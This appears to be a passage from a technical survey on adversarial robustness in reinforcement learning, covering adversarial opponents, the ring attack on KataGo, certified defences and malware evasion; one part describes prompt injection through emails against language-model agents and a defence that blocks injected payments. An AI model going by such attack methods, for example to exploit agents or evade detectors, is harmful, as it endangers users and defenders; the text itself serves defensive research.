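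## Policies that withstand hostile opponents and disturbances

The attackers in the previous section changed only what the agent saw. Two other kinds of adversary do not tamper with the agent's sensors. One disturbs the environment, for instance by shoving a walking robot or making the floor slippery. The other is a second player in the same environment, who can do only what the rules or physics allow.

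With either of these adversaries, the agent sees the state correctly, but the next state depends on both sides' actions. Its distribution is p(s′ | s, a, b), where a is the agent's action and b is the adversary's. A shove and an opponent's move are mathematically the same except for the range of b. The designer of a simulation can let an adversary that creates disturbances do things no real opponent can, such as changing the friction in mid-stride, while a second player has only legal moves. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a pedestrian who can change a self-driving car's camera image by walking somewhere else, but cannot make a building disappear from it.

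### Training against a disturbance

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained a robot's policy together with an adversary that applies forces to the robot. They reasoned that an error in a simulator acts like an extra force. For example, if the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, additional forces act on the robot's feet against the direction of motion. A policy that copes with any force up to some size should therefore cope with many errors that nobody anticipated.

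RARL trains a policy, called the protagonist, in a two-player zero-sum game against an adversary. At each step both players see the state and act, then the protagonist receives the reward r and the adversary receives −r. The two take turns learning while the other's policy stays fixed, as in ATLA, but the adversary applies forces instead of falsifying observations.

Pinto and colleagues tested RARL on five MuJoCo tasks. The adversary pushed Hopper's foot, for example, or HalfCheetah's torso and feet. Its pushes made sense to a human observer. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, it pushed the pole further over if the pole was already tilting. If the pole was upright and the cart was moving fast, it pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up even more to stay underneath.

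The researchers trained 50 policies per task with each method. Without any disturbance, the best RARL policy beat the best ordinary one on HalfCheetah (5,444 to 5,093) and Walker2d (5,854 to 5,418), and the two were about level on the other three tasks. RARL policies also kept more of their reward when the testers changed the robot's mass or the friction of the floor, though this shows generalisation more than robustness in the strict sense. The researchers tested robustness more directly by training new adversaries against the finished policies. RARL did better there too, but Pinto and colleagues attribute this to its training on similar adversaries, and the new ones came from the same training method.

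### Why the training may never settle

Ideally, the two players would reach a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither player can gain by changing only its own. In a zero-sum game, the protagonist's equilibrium policy solves the max-min problem, so it is the robust policy. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) notes that an equilibrium is certain to exist if the sets of states and actions are finite. Alternating training may still fail to reach it.

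Training a protagonist and an adversary against each other can cycle endlessly, as in rock-paper-scissors. If the adversary plays rock, the protagonist learns paper. The adversary then learns scissors, the protagonist learns rock, and the cycle continues. The equilibrium is to play each move at random a third of the time, which breaks even on average against any opponent, but this training never reaches it. Whenever the developer stops, the protagonist has a policy that loses every game to one of the three moves. A walking robot could cycle in the same way, learning to brace against pushes from the left while forgetting how to handle pushes from the right.

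Smaller updates and randomised policies can dampen such cycles, but neural networks also make the optimisation harder. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) describes it as strongly non-convex and non-concave, so each player can get stuck on a policy that is better only than similar policies. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) replaces RARL's game, in which the players choose simultaneously, with a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a policy and the other responds to it.

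### An adversary that is too strong

The limit on the adversary's force in RARL is hard to set. With no force, RARL is ordinary training, but with too much, the protagonist falls no matter what it does, so every action leads to equally bad results and it learns nothing. Pinto and colleagues warned that very large forces make learning unstable.

According to *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the adversary's best choice in a zero-sum game is almost always the largest permitted disturbance. The paper therefore adds a cooperative part to the adversary's reward, which favours disturbances that the protagonist can recover from. The method with bounded-rationality curricula starts with a largely random adversary and makes it more rational during training.

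Both remedies adjust the adversary as a whole, but the same disturbance can be harmless in one place and fatal in another. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a narrow bridge. An agent can lose nearly all its sensor information in an open field and still recover, but the same loss on the bridge makes crossing practically impossible, however long the agent trains. If there is another route, the agent should learn to take it. Otherwise, the attack has to be weaker on the bridge or training fails.

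Their answer is to limit the damage an attack does instead of its size. Let Q(s, a) be the best achievable return after taking action a in state s without an attack, and Q_worst(s, a) the best achievable return under the strongest attack in the permitted set. An attack is α-reward-preserving if some policy adapted to it can still achieve at least

Q_worst(s, a) + α × [ Q(s, a) − Q_worst(s, a) ].

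Suppose the bridge is worth 100 without an attack and 20 in the worst case. With α = 0.6, the attacker must leave the agent able to earn at least 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68. Suppose a detour is worth 80 without an attack and 60 in the worst case, which gives it a floor of 72. If the attacker pushes both routes down to their floors, the agent does better on the detour. With α = 0.8, the floors are 84 for the bridge and 76 for the detour, so the agent crosses the bridge. In general, the agent switches to the safer route when the gain in the worst case is more than α/(1−α) times the loss without an attack.

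This works only if the strongest attack leaves some difference between the routes. If it reduces both to zero, the floors at α = 0.6 are 60 for the bridge and 48 for the other route, so the agent prefers the bridge, as it would without an attack. The agent can then learn to recover from disturbances but has no reason to avoid dangerous places.

For deep reinforcement learning, Schott and colleagues separate an attack's direction from its strength. An existing method supplies the direction. A learned value network then estimates the return for 40 candidate strengths, each three-quarters of the one before, and the program finds the largest strength whose estimated return stays above the floor. The program uses a random strength that occasionally exceeds this limit, so that the value network also learns the effects of strong attacks. Because the best policies under attack are unknown, the program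 uses a slowly updated copy of the agent in their place, which makes the floor an estimate.

They tested this on HalfCheetah. Agents trained against one fixed attack strength did well at that strength and poorly at very different ones. Training against random strengths gave broader protection, and training with reward-preserving attacks did better still, with the best results at α = 0.6. That agent also earned more than the others when nobody attacked it. These experiments used three training runs per setting, and the attacks only falsified observations. Disturbances like those on the bridge appear only in a small grid world, where an agent trained with a standard robust method stayed away from the goal and the version with α = 0.3 reached it. The main comparison also used the same gradient attack for training and testing, so it measures tolerance of different attack strengths more than of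 different attackers.

### Opponents that win by playing badly

A second player has far less power than an adversary who can apply forces at will. To test whether such a player could still break a policy, Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps, each against older versions of its opponent. The attacker had black-box access and could play against the victim as often as it liked. Because the victim's policy was frozen, the attacker could train with ordinary PPO, as SA-RL does. Its training took 20 million time steps, less than 3% as many as the victim's, and ran for about eight hours on four processor cores.

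In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. The ordinary blocker, trained by self-play, won 47% of games. An attacker in the blocker's role won 86%. It never stood up but lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

Gleave and colleagues then hid the opponent's position from the runner by replacing it with a constant value. The blinded runner did worse against the ordinary blocker, losing 78% of games, but it beat the attacker in 99%. The attacker had therefore been winning by influencing what the runner saw. Its posture worked like the crafted pixels in Pong, but the attacker produced the harmful observation through legal moves. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games, so unusual behaviour alone was not enough to beat the runner.

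The attack was less effective when the attacker had fewer ways to influence the victim. In sumo, the player who falls first loses, so the attacker could not lie down. It knelt in the centre of the ring instead, and one victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the attacker won 62% and 45% of games, less than ordinary opponents did. It did much worse against four-legged robots, which observe 15 numbers about their opponent's joints, than against humanoids, which observe 24.

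Training the runner against its attacker reduced the attacker's win rate from 87% to about 10%, but the runner lost its ability to play against the ordinary blocker. Training against both opponents mostly prevented this. Gleave and colleagues then repeated the attack on the retrained runners. The new attackers won at least as often as the first, but they did it differently, by lying in the runner's path and tripping it. The retraining had apparently protected the runner against being confused by an opponent, but not against physical contact.

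### The ring that KataGo misjudges

These robots were not very good at their games, which might explain their weakness. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this explanation in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, using KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Connected stones of one colour form a group, which the opponent captures by filling every empty point next to it.

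KataGo learns by self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a tree search then looks ahead. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions examined per move. At 4,096 visits, the 2022 version was already much stronger than any human.

The attacker had grey-box access, meaning it could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. It started from a randomly initialised network and trained only on games against frozen copies of KataGo, beginning with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones with more search. In its own search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

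Training the first attacker took the equivalent of 20 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the formal scoring rules. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version.

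Training a new attacker against the patched program took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, and exposed a more serious flaw. The attacker gets KataGo to build a ring-shaped group around a few of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the group at almost any time by capturing the stones inside, but it doesn't because its network rates the ring as safe. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before it loses the group, sometimes until one move before.

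| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

More search helps, but ten million visits can take over an hour per move on good home hardware. The last two rates come from only 50 games each.

The attacker loses to amateurs, but its trick is simple enough for people to learn. One member of the team, a Go expert, studied its games and then won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. For comparison, The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the world's top player, Shin Jin-seo, beat a current KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone advantage. Shin had said beforehand that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game", as Son reported in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*.

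Other superhuman Go programs share the flaw. Without retraining, the attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, and human players have since beaten several more programs with the ring. The trick is now common knowledge among professionals. In August 2026 the Chinese champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that deliberately foolish-looking play could beat the best programs even with a nine-stone handicap, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). His example was AlphaGo, which retired in 2017, so his remark doesn't show whether KataGo's latest version is vulnerable.

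### Three attempts to repair KataGo

Robustness seems easy to achieve in Go because the programs are far stronger than people, an attacker has only a few hundred legal moves, and the ring attack is so well defined that a novice can learn to stop it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. They wanted a program that would not lose through blunders an ordinary player would avoid, and they wanted training an attacker against it to take a lot of compute.

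KataGo's developer had already begun the first defence in December 2022, starting 0.08% of self-play games from hand-written positions with a ring attack in progress. The share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. The training stopped the original attacker, which by May 2023 won none of 50 games against a version that used only 32 visits. But Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits by using a slightly different ring.

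Tseng and colleagues attacked two later versions of KataGo. A retrained ring attacker won 65% of games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits. Another attacker used a new method to get KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. KataGo does this predicting that it can take one back, but the attacker arranges the game so that the recapture would repeat an earlier position of the whole board, which Go forbids. The developer added examples of both attacks to KataGo's training, but the May 2024 version still lost 56% of games at 65,536 visits to a new attacker with a larger, oblong ring.

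The second defence was iterated adversarial training, which alternates training in a similar way to RARL. The researchers trained KataGo against the current attacker, trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. In each round, 18% of KataGo's games were against the attacker and the rest were self-play. KataGo quickly learned to beat each attacker more than 95% of the time at 256 visits, and it kept beating the attackers from earlier rounds. The attacker trained against the final version still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

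Tseng and colleagues also trained two attackers that had not taken part in the nine rounds. One started from a checkpoint that had not yet learned the ring attack. It learned one anyway and won 81% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, which is well above the search KataGo needs to beat any human. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%. The defence also made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go. With equal search, the 2022 network that the training started from won 66% of its games against the hardened one.

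The third defence replaced the network's architecture. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Its developer suspected that such a network evaluates a group's safety by a local rule that fails for large rings. A vision transformer can relate distant points directly. Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch by self-play until it reached about the level of top human players. The original ring attacker, which had never played against it, won 2.5% of games, and a retrained attacker won 78%.

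The table shows how new attackers fared. An attacker's cost includes the cost of any earlier attacker it started from.

| Version of KataGo | Attacker's method | Attacker's win rate (visits) | Attacker's training cost, as a share of the victim's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, 2022 | Ring | 97% (4,096) | 10% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 91% (512) | 6% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Ring | 65% (4,096), 27% (65,536) | 13% |
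| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | Ring | 75% (4,096), 56% (65,536) | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, final attacker of the series | 59% (4,096), 42% (65,536) | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, new attacker | 81% (512), 4% (4,096) | 5% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, second new attacker | 91% (512) | 9% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 78% (65,536) | 467% |

The first row gives 10% rather than Wang and colleagues' 14% because Tseng and colleagues estimated that KataGo took more compute to train. The percentages make the attacks look less compute-intensive than they are. Even the 5% attacker took 1,401 GPU-days, or almost four years on a single GPU. The attacker used against the transformer took more compute to train than the transformer itself, which had received very little training by KataGo's standards. However, a human expert was able to copy several of these attacks without any training compute.

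### Where the argument for self-play fails

Many people expected self-play to produce robust players because the agent trains only against an opponent trained to win.

- In a zero-sum game, nobody can beat an equilibrium policy on average.
- Idealised self-play converges to an equilibrium.
- Self-play with a large neural network comes close enough to the idealised version that few exploitable weaknesses remain.

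The first two premises are theorems. The idealised versions avoid cycling endlessly, as in rock-paper-scissors, by responding to the average of all past opponents instead of the latest one. The third premise is an empirical claim, and KataGo is a counterexample. A player at equilibrium would at least break even against anyone if the two took turns playing black, but KataGo lost 97% of its games to an opponent that amateurs can beat.

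The ring attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the ring attacker, so even a superhuman player can be part of a cycle like rock-paper-scissors. There was still a good reason to believe the third premise. Wang and colleagues recount that earlier researchers had argued that such cycles occur mainly among weak players, and that in real games such as Go, the stronger the players are, the more closely they fit a single ranking. If that were so, a program that beats the strongest opponents would have little risk of losing to weak ones.

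Self-play probably misses the ring because both sides misjudge it in the same way. If the network rates a ring as safe, the copy playing against it does too, and so rarely tries to surround one. The attack then almost never occurs in training, so the error isn't corrected. An independent attacker that learns from its own wins and losses doesn't have this problem. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the likely cause, since the flaw survived a change of architecture, but their experiment cannot rule out a more general limit of deep learning.

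### Whether more adversarial training would repair it

Defenders of self-play can argue that KataGo has not seen enough attacks. The forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* describes two possibilities: KataGo may have learned nearly the right concepts, with one or two bugs that adversarial training could remove, or new attackers may always be able to find another error.

Some evidence favours the reply. The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes defending against any fixed attack as quick and easy. Attacks on hardened versions also needed more computing for each percentage point of win rate, and one of the new attackers almost never won once KataGo searched 4,096 positions. Nine rounds is also a small number. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to stop them, so a more efficient way of finding them would allow far more rounds.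 One candidate is MADRID, a method in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) that trains no attacker and instead searches for situations in which a policy blunders.

KataGo seems to have learned the individual attacks rather than the idea behind them. Every attacker in the nine rounds used a ring, though the rings differed in size, position and the shape of the stones inside. A human can defeat them all with the same reply, but each new variety was a new problem for KataGo. If training on many rings does not teach a network about rings in general, a larger collection will help only if it covers nearly all of them, and the two-stone gift shows that other kinds of flaw need covering too.

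Training against a variety of disturbances may not help much by itself. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) studies an attacker that removes some of a player's actions, in games including a simplified form of poker. Training with randomly dropped actions improved the player's result under attack from −2.45 to −1.82, but training on a collection of persistent random restrictions left it at −2.64, slightly worse than no defence. Presumably, the random restrictions seldom matched the ones an attacker would choose.

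The experiments support the claim that adversarial training makes attacks require more resources and work less reliably, but not the stronger claim that it would remove the flaw at a practical scale. Nobody has run adversarial training long enough to rule that out, and the latest version that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024.

The alternative is to make the third premise hold by changing how the agent trains. Both Go teams suggest methods that maintain a population of different opponents, or that aim at the equilibrium more directly, as DeepNash did for Stratego. Tseng and colleagues also suggest letting the defender keep learning after release. All the attackers in this section trained against a victim whose policy was fixed, whereas a person who loses to the ring once will look out for it in the next game. But Gleave and colleagues point out that developers of safety-critical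 systems freeze a policy once they have tested it, because further training could introduce new faults.

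## What can be proved about a policy's robustness

KataGo learned to beat the original ring attacker, but a retrained attacker soon started winning again. Testing against known attacks cannot rule this out. A certificate is a proved lower bound on a policy's performance under every permitted attack, including those nobody has invented yet. If the best known attack cuts a policy's return to 80 and a certificate guarantees 50, the true worst-case return is between 50 and 80.

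### What the guarantee covers

The narrowest certificate covers a single action. It gives a radius within which no change to the observation alters the policy's choice. That choice may still be bad, as with the player in the two-state game who always says "left" and so has an infinite radius but is wrong half the time.

A certificate for the return covers a whole episode, as the worst-case definition of robustness requires. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) starts instead from the lowest acceptable value and computes how far the observation probabilities can drift before the policy's value falls below it. For a network defender, this would show how unreliable the alerts can become before the policy no longer meets that minimum.

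A statistical bound is weaker. The tester chooses a distribution of attacks, samples from it, counts the successes and computes a confidence interval for the attack success rate, as *Lumos* (2025) describes for language models. If none of 300 sampled attacks succeeds, the rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, but only for attacks drawn from that distribution, and a real attacker can use others. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) certifies a defence that randomly alters characters in a prompt, but the certificate uses parameters fitted separately to each model and type of attack, so a new type of attack would need a new fit. Statistical methods can also prove weakness. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) proves lower bounds on the probability that a model responds harmfully to a given prompt, even when such responses are extremely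 rare.

### Bounding a network's outputs

Interval bound propagation is the simplest way to certify an action. It tracks the lowest and highest values that each number in the network can take.

1. Each input becomes an interval, from ε below its observed value to ε above.
2. For the lowest value of a weighted sum, the program takes the low end of every input with a positive weight and the high end of every input with a negative weight. For the highest value it does the reverse.
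3. The program applies the activation function to both ends. A common one is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.
4. After the last layer, the program compares the intervals of the actions.

A tiny network might have one input x, two hidden units h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(1 − x), and two action values, Q(up) = 2h₁ and Q(down) = h₁ + h₂. If x is 0.8, "up" is worth 1.6 and "down" is worth 1.0.

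| | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.6 to 1.0 |
| h₁ | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.6 to 1.0 |
| h₂ | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.4 |
| Q(up) | 1.4 to 1.8 | 1.2 to 2.0 |
| Q(down) | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.6 to 1.4 |

When ε is 0.1, the lower bound on Q(up) is above the upper bound on Q(down), so the action is certified. When ε is 0.2, the intervals overlap and the method can't certify the action, even though the policy would still always choose "up". Q(down) is exactly 1 for every x between 0 and 1, because h₂ falls whenever h₁ rises. The interval method bounds h₁ and h₂ separately, so its bound on Q(down) includes cases where both are high at once.

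A policy without a certificate can therefore still be robust. The bounds get looser with each layer, and *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) notes that interval bounds often become useless on deep networks. Tighter methods take longer, and finding the exact answer is NP-hard, as Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) explain in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*.

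RADIAL-RL, which Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, trains the network so that these simple bounds become useful. Its loss is a weighted sum of the usual loss and a robustness term. For DQN, the robustness term penalises each alternative action by

value gap × max(0, its upper bound − the chosen action's lower bound + half the value gap).

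In the example with ε at 0.2, the value gap is 0.6 and the penalty is 0.6 × (1.4 − 1.2 + 0.3) = 0.3. If "down" were nearly as good as "up", the penalty would be close to zero, since switching between them would do little harm.

Oikarinen and colleagues trained agents to withstand pixel changes of up to 1/255 and then attacked them with PGD. At 5/255, the RADIAL agent still scored a perfect 21 on Pong, while SA-DQN fell to −19.75, although interval bounds at 1/255 certified all of SA-DQN's actions and only 89% of RADIAL's. The share of certified actions predicts the return poorly, partly because it counts harmless changes of action as failures.

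An ordinary agent trained with a different algorithm, A3C, also scored 21 on Pong under PGD at 1/255. Oikarinen and colleagues then calculated that it would score −21 if, at every step, it took the worst action that the bounds could not rule out. Either a much stronger attack exists or the bounds are very loose, and we can't tell which from these two scores. The score of −21 is not a certificate either, because the worst action now may not lead to the worst episode. An exact calculation has to follow every possible sequence of actions, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the length of the game.

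Oikarinen and colleagues choose not to call RADIAL a "certified defence" because training with bounds guarantees nothing about observations the agent has not yet seen. Later papers still use the technique. *DRL-Based Robust Multi-Timescale Anti-Jamming Approaches under State Uncertainty* (2025) applies interval bounds to an agent that protects radio links from jamming, and *BernBRS* (2026) adds the width of the action intervals to PPO's loss.

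### Smoothing a policy with noise

Randomised smoothing needs no access to the network's layers. The agent adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of its observation and averages the resulting action values. If the difference between two observations is small compared with σ, their noisy copies have almost the same distribution, so their average action values must also be close, even if the network's output changes sharply between nearby observations.

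In *CROP*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) turn this into a radius for one action. With the action values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and with q₁ and q₂ as the averages for the best and second-best actions, the radius is

r = (σ/2) × [ Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂) ],

where Φ⁻¹(q) is the point below which a share q of the standard normal distribution lies. If q₁ is 0.8, q₂ is 0.4 and σ is 0.1, the radius is 0.05 × (0.84 + 0.25), or about 0.055. It limits the total length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Changing all 28,224 numbers in an Atari observation by 1/255 has a length of 0.66, so this certificate would cover such a change only at a twelfth of that size. More noise can enlarge the radius, but it also blurs the differences between actions, which shrinks it.

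The averages are estimated from samples, so the certificate holds with high confidence instead of certainty. Unlike the statistical bound in *Lumos*, it covers every attack within the radius, because sampling affects only the estimate of the averages.

If every action in an episode has a certificate, the attack can't change any of them, so the return stays the same. This guarantee no longer holds if even one step is uncertified. If each step has a 99% chance of being certifiable, independently of the others, only 37% of 100-step episodes are certified at every step. With continuous actions, such as a robot's joint movements, a certificate usually limits how far the attack can shift each action, and Marzari and colleagues warn that small errors can compound over a long episode.

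Wu and colleagues deal with the gaps by searching a tree. At each state, the program works out which actions an attack of a given size could cause, follows all of them, and takes the lowest return of any branch. This is a lower bound on the episode's return, but only in a deterministic environment, and the tree can grow very quickly. On the road-crossing game Freeway, RADIAL had the best certificates of nine methods. On Pong, the search gave non-zero guarantees only for a small range of attack sizes.

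### When the attacker reacts

The usual proof for smoothing concerns a single input, such as a photograph. The attacker picks a change before the defender draws the noise, so the change shifts the distribution of noisy copies by a known distance without altering its shape. The proof compares the shifted distribution with the original.

During an episode, the attacker can see how the noise affects the policy's actions. If the noise in one frame makes a Pong paddle move too low or too high, the attacker can choose the change to the next frame to keep it there. The second change then depends on the noise drawn for the first frame. As a result, the joint distribution of the two noisy frames under attack is no longer a shifted copy of the original, so the single-input proof doesn't apply.

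In *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) supply a proof that does. They first show that an attacker gains nothing by acting randomly. They then show that the worst case over all possible environments and policies is no worse than against an attacker who spends the entire budget on one number in the first observation. That attacker merely shifts the cloud, so the familiar comparison works again. If the smoothed policy reaches some score with probability p when nobody attacks, then under any attack of total length B it does so with probability at least

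Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ ).

A policy that wins 95% of its games is guaranteed to win at least 74% under attack if B equals σ, and at least 36% if B is twice σ. An attacker may do better in a particular game by reacting, but cannot lower the win rate below these bounds.

To use the formula, Kumar and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes with noise added to every observation and took a 95% lower confidence limit on the result. On Pong and on the pole-balancing task, the guaranteed average was higher than the score of an undefended agent under an actual attack. However, B covers the whole episode, so an attacker who spreads it evenly over 100 observations can change each by only B/10. The Pong result covers only a single point, which takes about 100 steps, and the guarantees did not scale to a full game.

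Later work trains policies for better certificates. Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) observe in *CAMP in the Odyssey* that the guaranteed return drops rapidly to zero as the radius grows. By rewarding a larger radius during training, they achieve up to twice the guaranteed return of earlier methods. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026) train agents to avoid variable returns in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*. Some caution raises the guarantee, but too much lowers it.

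### A large radius and a poor policy

Ahmed (2026) tested several of these ideas together in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*. Four simulated robots share one policy and must reach their goals on an 8 × 8 grid within 64 steps. Each sees only the 5 × 5 area around it. If an attack makes one robot turn the wrong way, that robot can block the others.

The adversarial training starts from an ordinary PPO policy and attacks about 30% of the training observations, using a frozen copy of that policy to compute the attacks. It adds penalties for changes in action, including SA-PPO's penalty, and keeps the version of the policy that performs best under attack. Another method, MACER, adds a term that enlarges the certified radius. Ahmed applied MACER either while the policy was learning from its own experience or afterwards, by training a new network on a finished policy's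 runs.

Each policy faced 21 attack settings, with 30 episodes in each. Ten settings used gradient attacks and eleven used random noise or missing data. Success is the share of robots that reach their goals.

| Training | No attack | Average under attack | Worst setting | Mean certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 95.8% | 73.3% | 2.5% | 0.088 |
| Adversarial | 96.7% | 92.4% | 59.2% | 0.139 |
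| Adversarial, with MACER during training | 95.0% | 94.8% | 77.5% | 0.141 |
| MACER afterwards | 59.2% | 65.0% | 8.3% | 0.183 |
| Adversarial, with MACER afterwards | 57.5% | 61.4% | 0.8% | 0.207 |

The policy with the largest radius has the lowest success in every other column. According to Ahmed, the new network reaches situations that the finished policy never visited and that its training did not cover, so its actions there are stable but wrong.

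None of the success rates in the table is guaranteed. The certified radius applies only to a version of each policy that averages over noise. Ahmed deploys the policies without this averaging because it lowers their success rate to about 65% even when there is no attack. The radii are also far smaller than the attacks. An attack that changes each of an observation's 75 numbers by up to 0.20 can move the observation a Euclidean distance of up to 1.73.

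The 2.5% figure should also be treated with some caution. Ahmed attributes it to a one-step gradient attack with ε at 0.20, but a ten-step attack of the same size, with five random starts, left plain PPO at 72.5%. Ten steps should do at least as much harm as one, so either the longer attack was poorly tuned or a different setting produced the 2.5%. Under the ten-step attack, the best policy scored 82.5%, which puts it 10 points ahead of plain PPO instead of 75. At ε = 0.30 its lead was 33 points. The ranking of the three deployed policies is better supported than the size of the gap.

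### Attackers who rewrite a program or an email

A bound that holds for small pixel changes does not cover many other ways an image can change. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023), ordinarily trained agents withstood rotation and changes in brightness and contrast better than agents trained with RADIAL or a variant of SA-DQN.

The measure of change used for pixels does not suit programs. Adding 0.1 to a byte of machine code is meaningless, and inserting one byte at the start shifts every later byte, so almost every position differs when the two versions are compared byte by byte. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound on the numerical features that a malware detector computes, but such a bound does not establish which edits to the program keep those features within it.

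*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) instead counts the bytes an attacker inserts, deletes or replaces. Its detector makes many copies of a file, deletes 99.5% of the bytes in each at random, classifies each one and takes a majority vote. If an attacker inserts 128 bytes, a copy has a 53% chance (0.995 to the power 128) of containing none of them, so a nearly unanimous vote keeps its majority. At 139 bytes that chance falls below half, and even a unanimous vote is not enough for a guarantee. The median guarantee was 137 bytes, or about 0.06% of the file. Deleting 99.9% of the bytes raised the median to 688 but cut accuracy from 96.5% to 83.7%.

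Malware authors can easily exceed such limits. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) points out that off-the-shelf tools add whole sections to a program automatically. Four of the six published attacks that Huang and colleagues tried on their detector made changes well beyond what it could certify.

Defenders can reply that a bounded guarantee still rules out a whole class of attack. For a 10-kilobyte file, a radius of 128 bytes covers more than 10⁶⁰⁶ variants, too many to test one by one. Small edits are also a threat in practice. When Huang and colleagues ran a set of industry detection rules, 83% of the matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes, so an attacker could evade most of those rules with an edit of that size. Even with no limit on the edits, four of the six attacks succeeded least often against the smoothed detector.

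The reply is convincing when larger changes take the attacker more effort. Huang and colleagues argue that this holds for attacks that make many small edits one after another. It is much less true of an attacker who appends a large block at once.

The attacker writes the whole text of a malicious email, so there is no original from which to measure a radius. A guarantee can instead limit what the agent does after reading the email. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) does this by using ordinary code to check every action that changes something, such as a payment. Injected text cannot add such an action, and no such action can use a recipient or amount that the user did not state. No attack succeeded in 13,935 attacked episodes of AgentDojo, a test suite for language-model agents. The guarantee holds however the attacker words the email, but it does not stop the email from distorting a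 summary that the agent writes for the user.

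## Malware and intrusion detectors trained against learned attackers

For a typical program, the smoothed malware detector's certificates cover edits of at most a few hundred bytes, and malware authors can change far more than that. The usual alternative is adversarial training, in which the developer disguises known malware and trains the detector to recognise it. This requires many disguised programs that still work, and reinforcement learning is one way to produce them.

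### Why gradients fit programs badly

A detector computes features from a program, such as the names of the files it opens, and then classifies those features. Researchers call the set of possible programs the problem space and the set of possible feature values the feature space. For images the two are nearly the same, because almost any small change to the pixels gives another valid picture. For programs, a gradient shows which changes to the features would make the detector less likely to flag the program, but there may be no working program with those features.

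Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train your Antivirus*, studied a detector that reads reports from a sandbox, an isolated machine that runs a suspicious program and records what it does. If the program writes a file and then launches it, the file's name appears in the report's lists of all files, written files and executed commands. A gradient attack might remove the name from only one list, creating a report that no program could produce. The attacker can look for the nearest report that a real program could produce, but this takes extra computation and often leads away from the gradient's direction.

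Attackers are restricted in the kinds of edit they can make but hardly at all in the number, so a limit on the size of the change, like the ε for pixels, doesn't fit either.

Adversarial training protects a detector mainly against the kinds of changes used in training, so a developer who trains on gradient attacks may be preparing the detector for programs that cannot exist. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues cite earlier findings that such training can make a model more vulnerable to other attacks. They conclude that a developer should train on every edit a real attacker could make, and only those.

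### Evasion as a series of edits

Reinforcement learning gets around the problem by starting from a working program and allowing only edits that keep it working. Evasion then becomes a Markov decision process:

- The state is the current version of the program, or a numerical summary of it.
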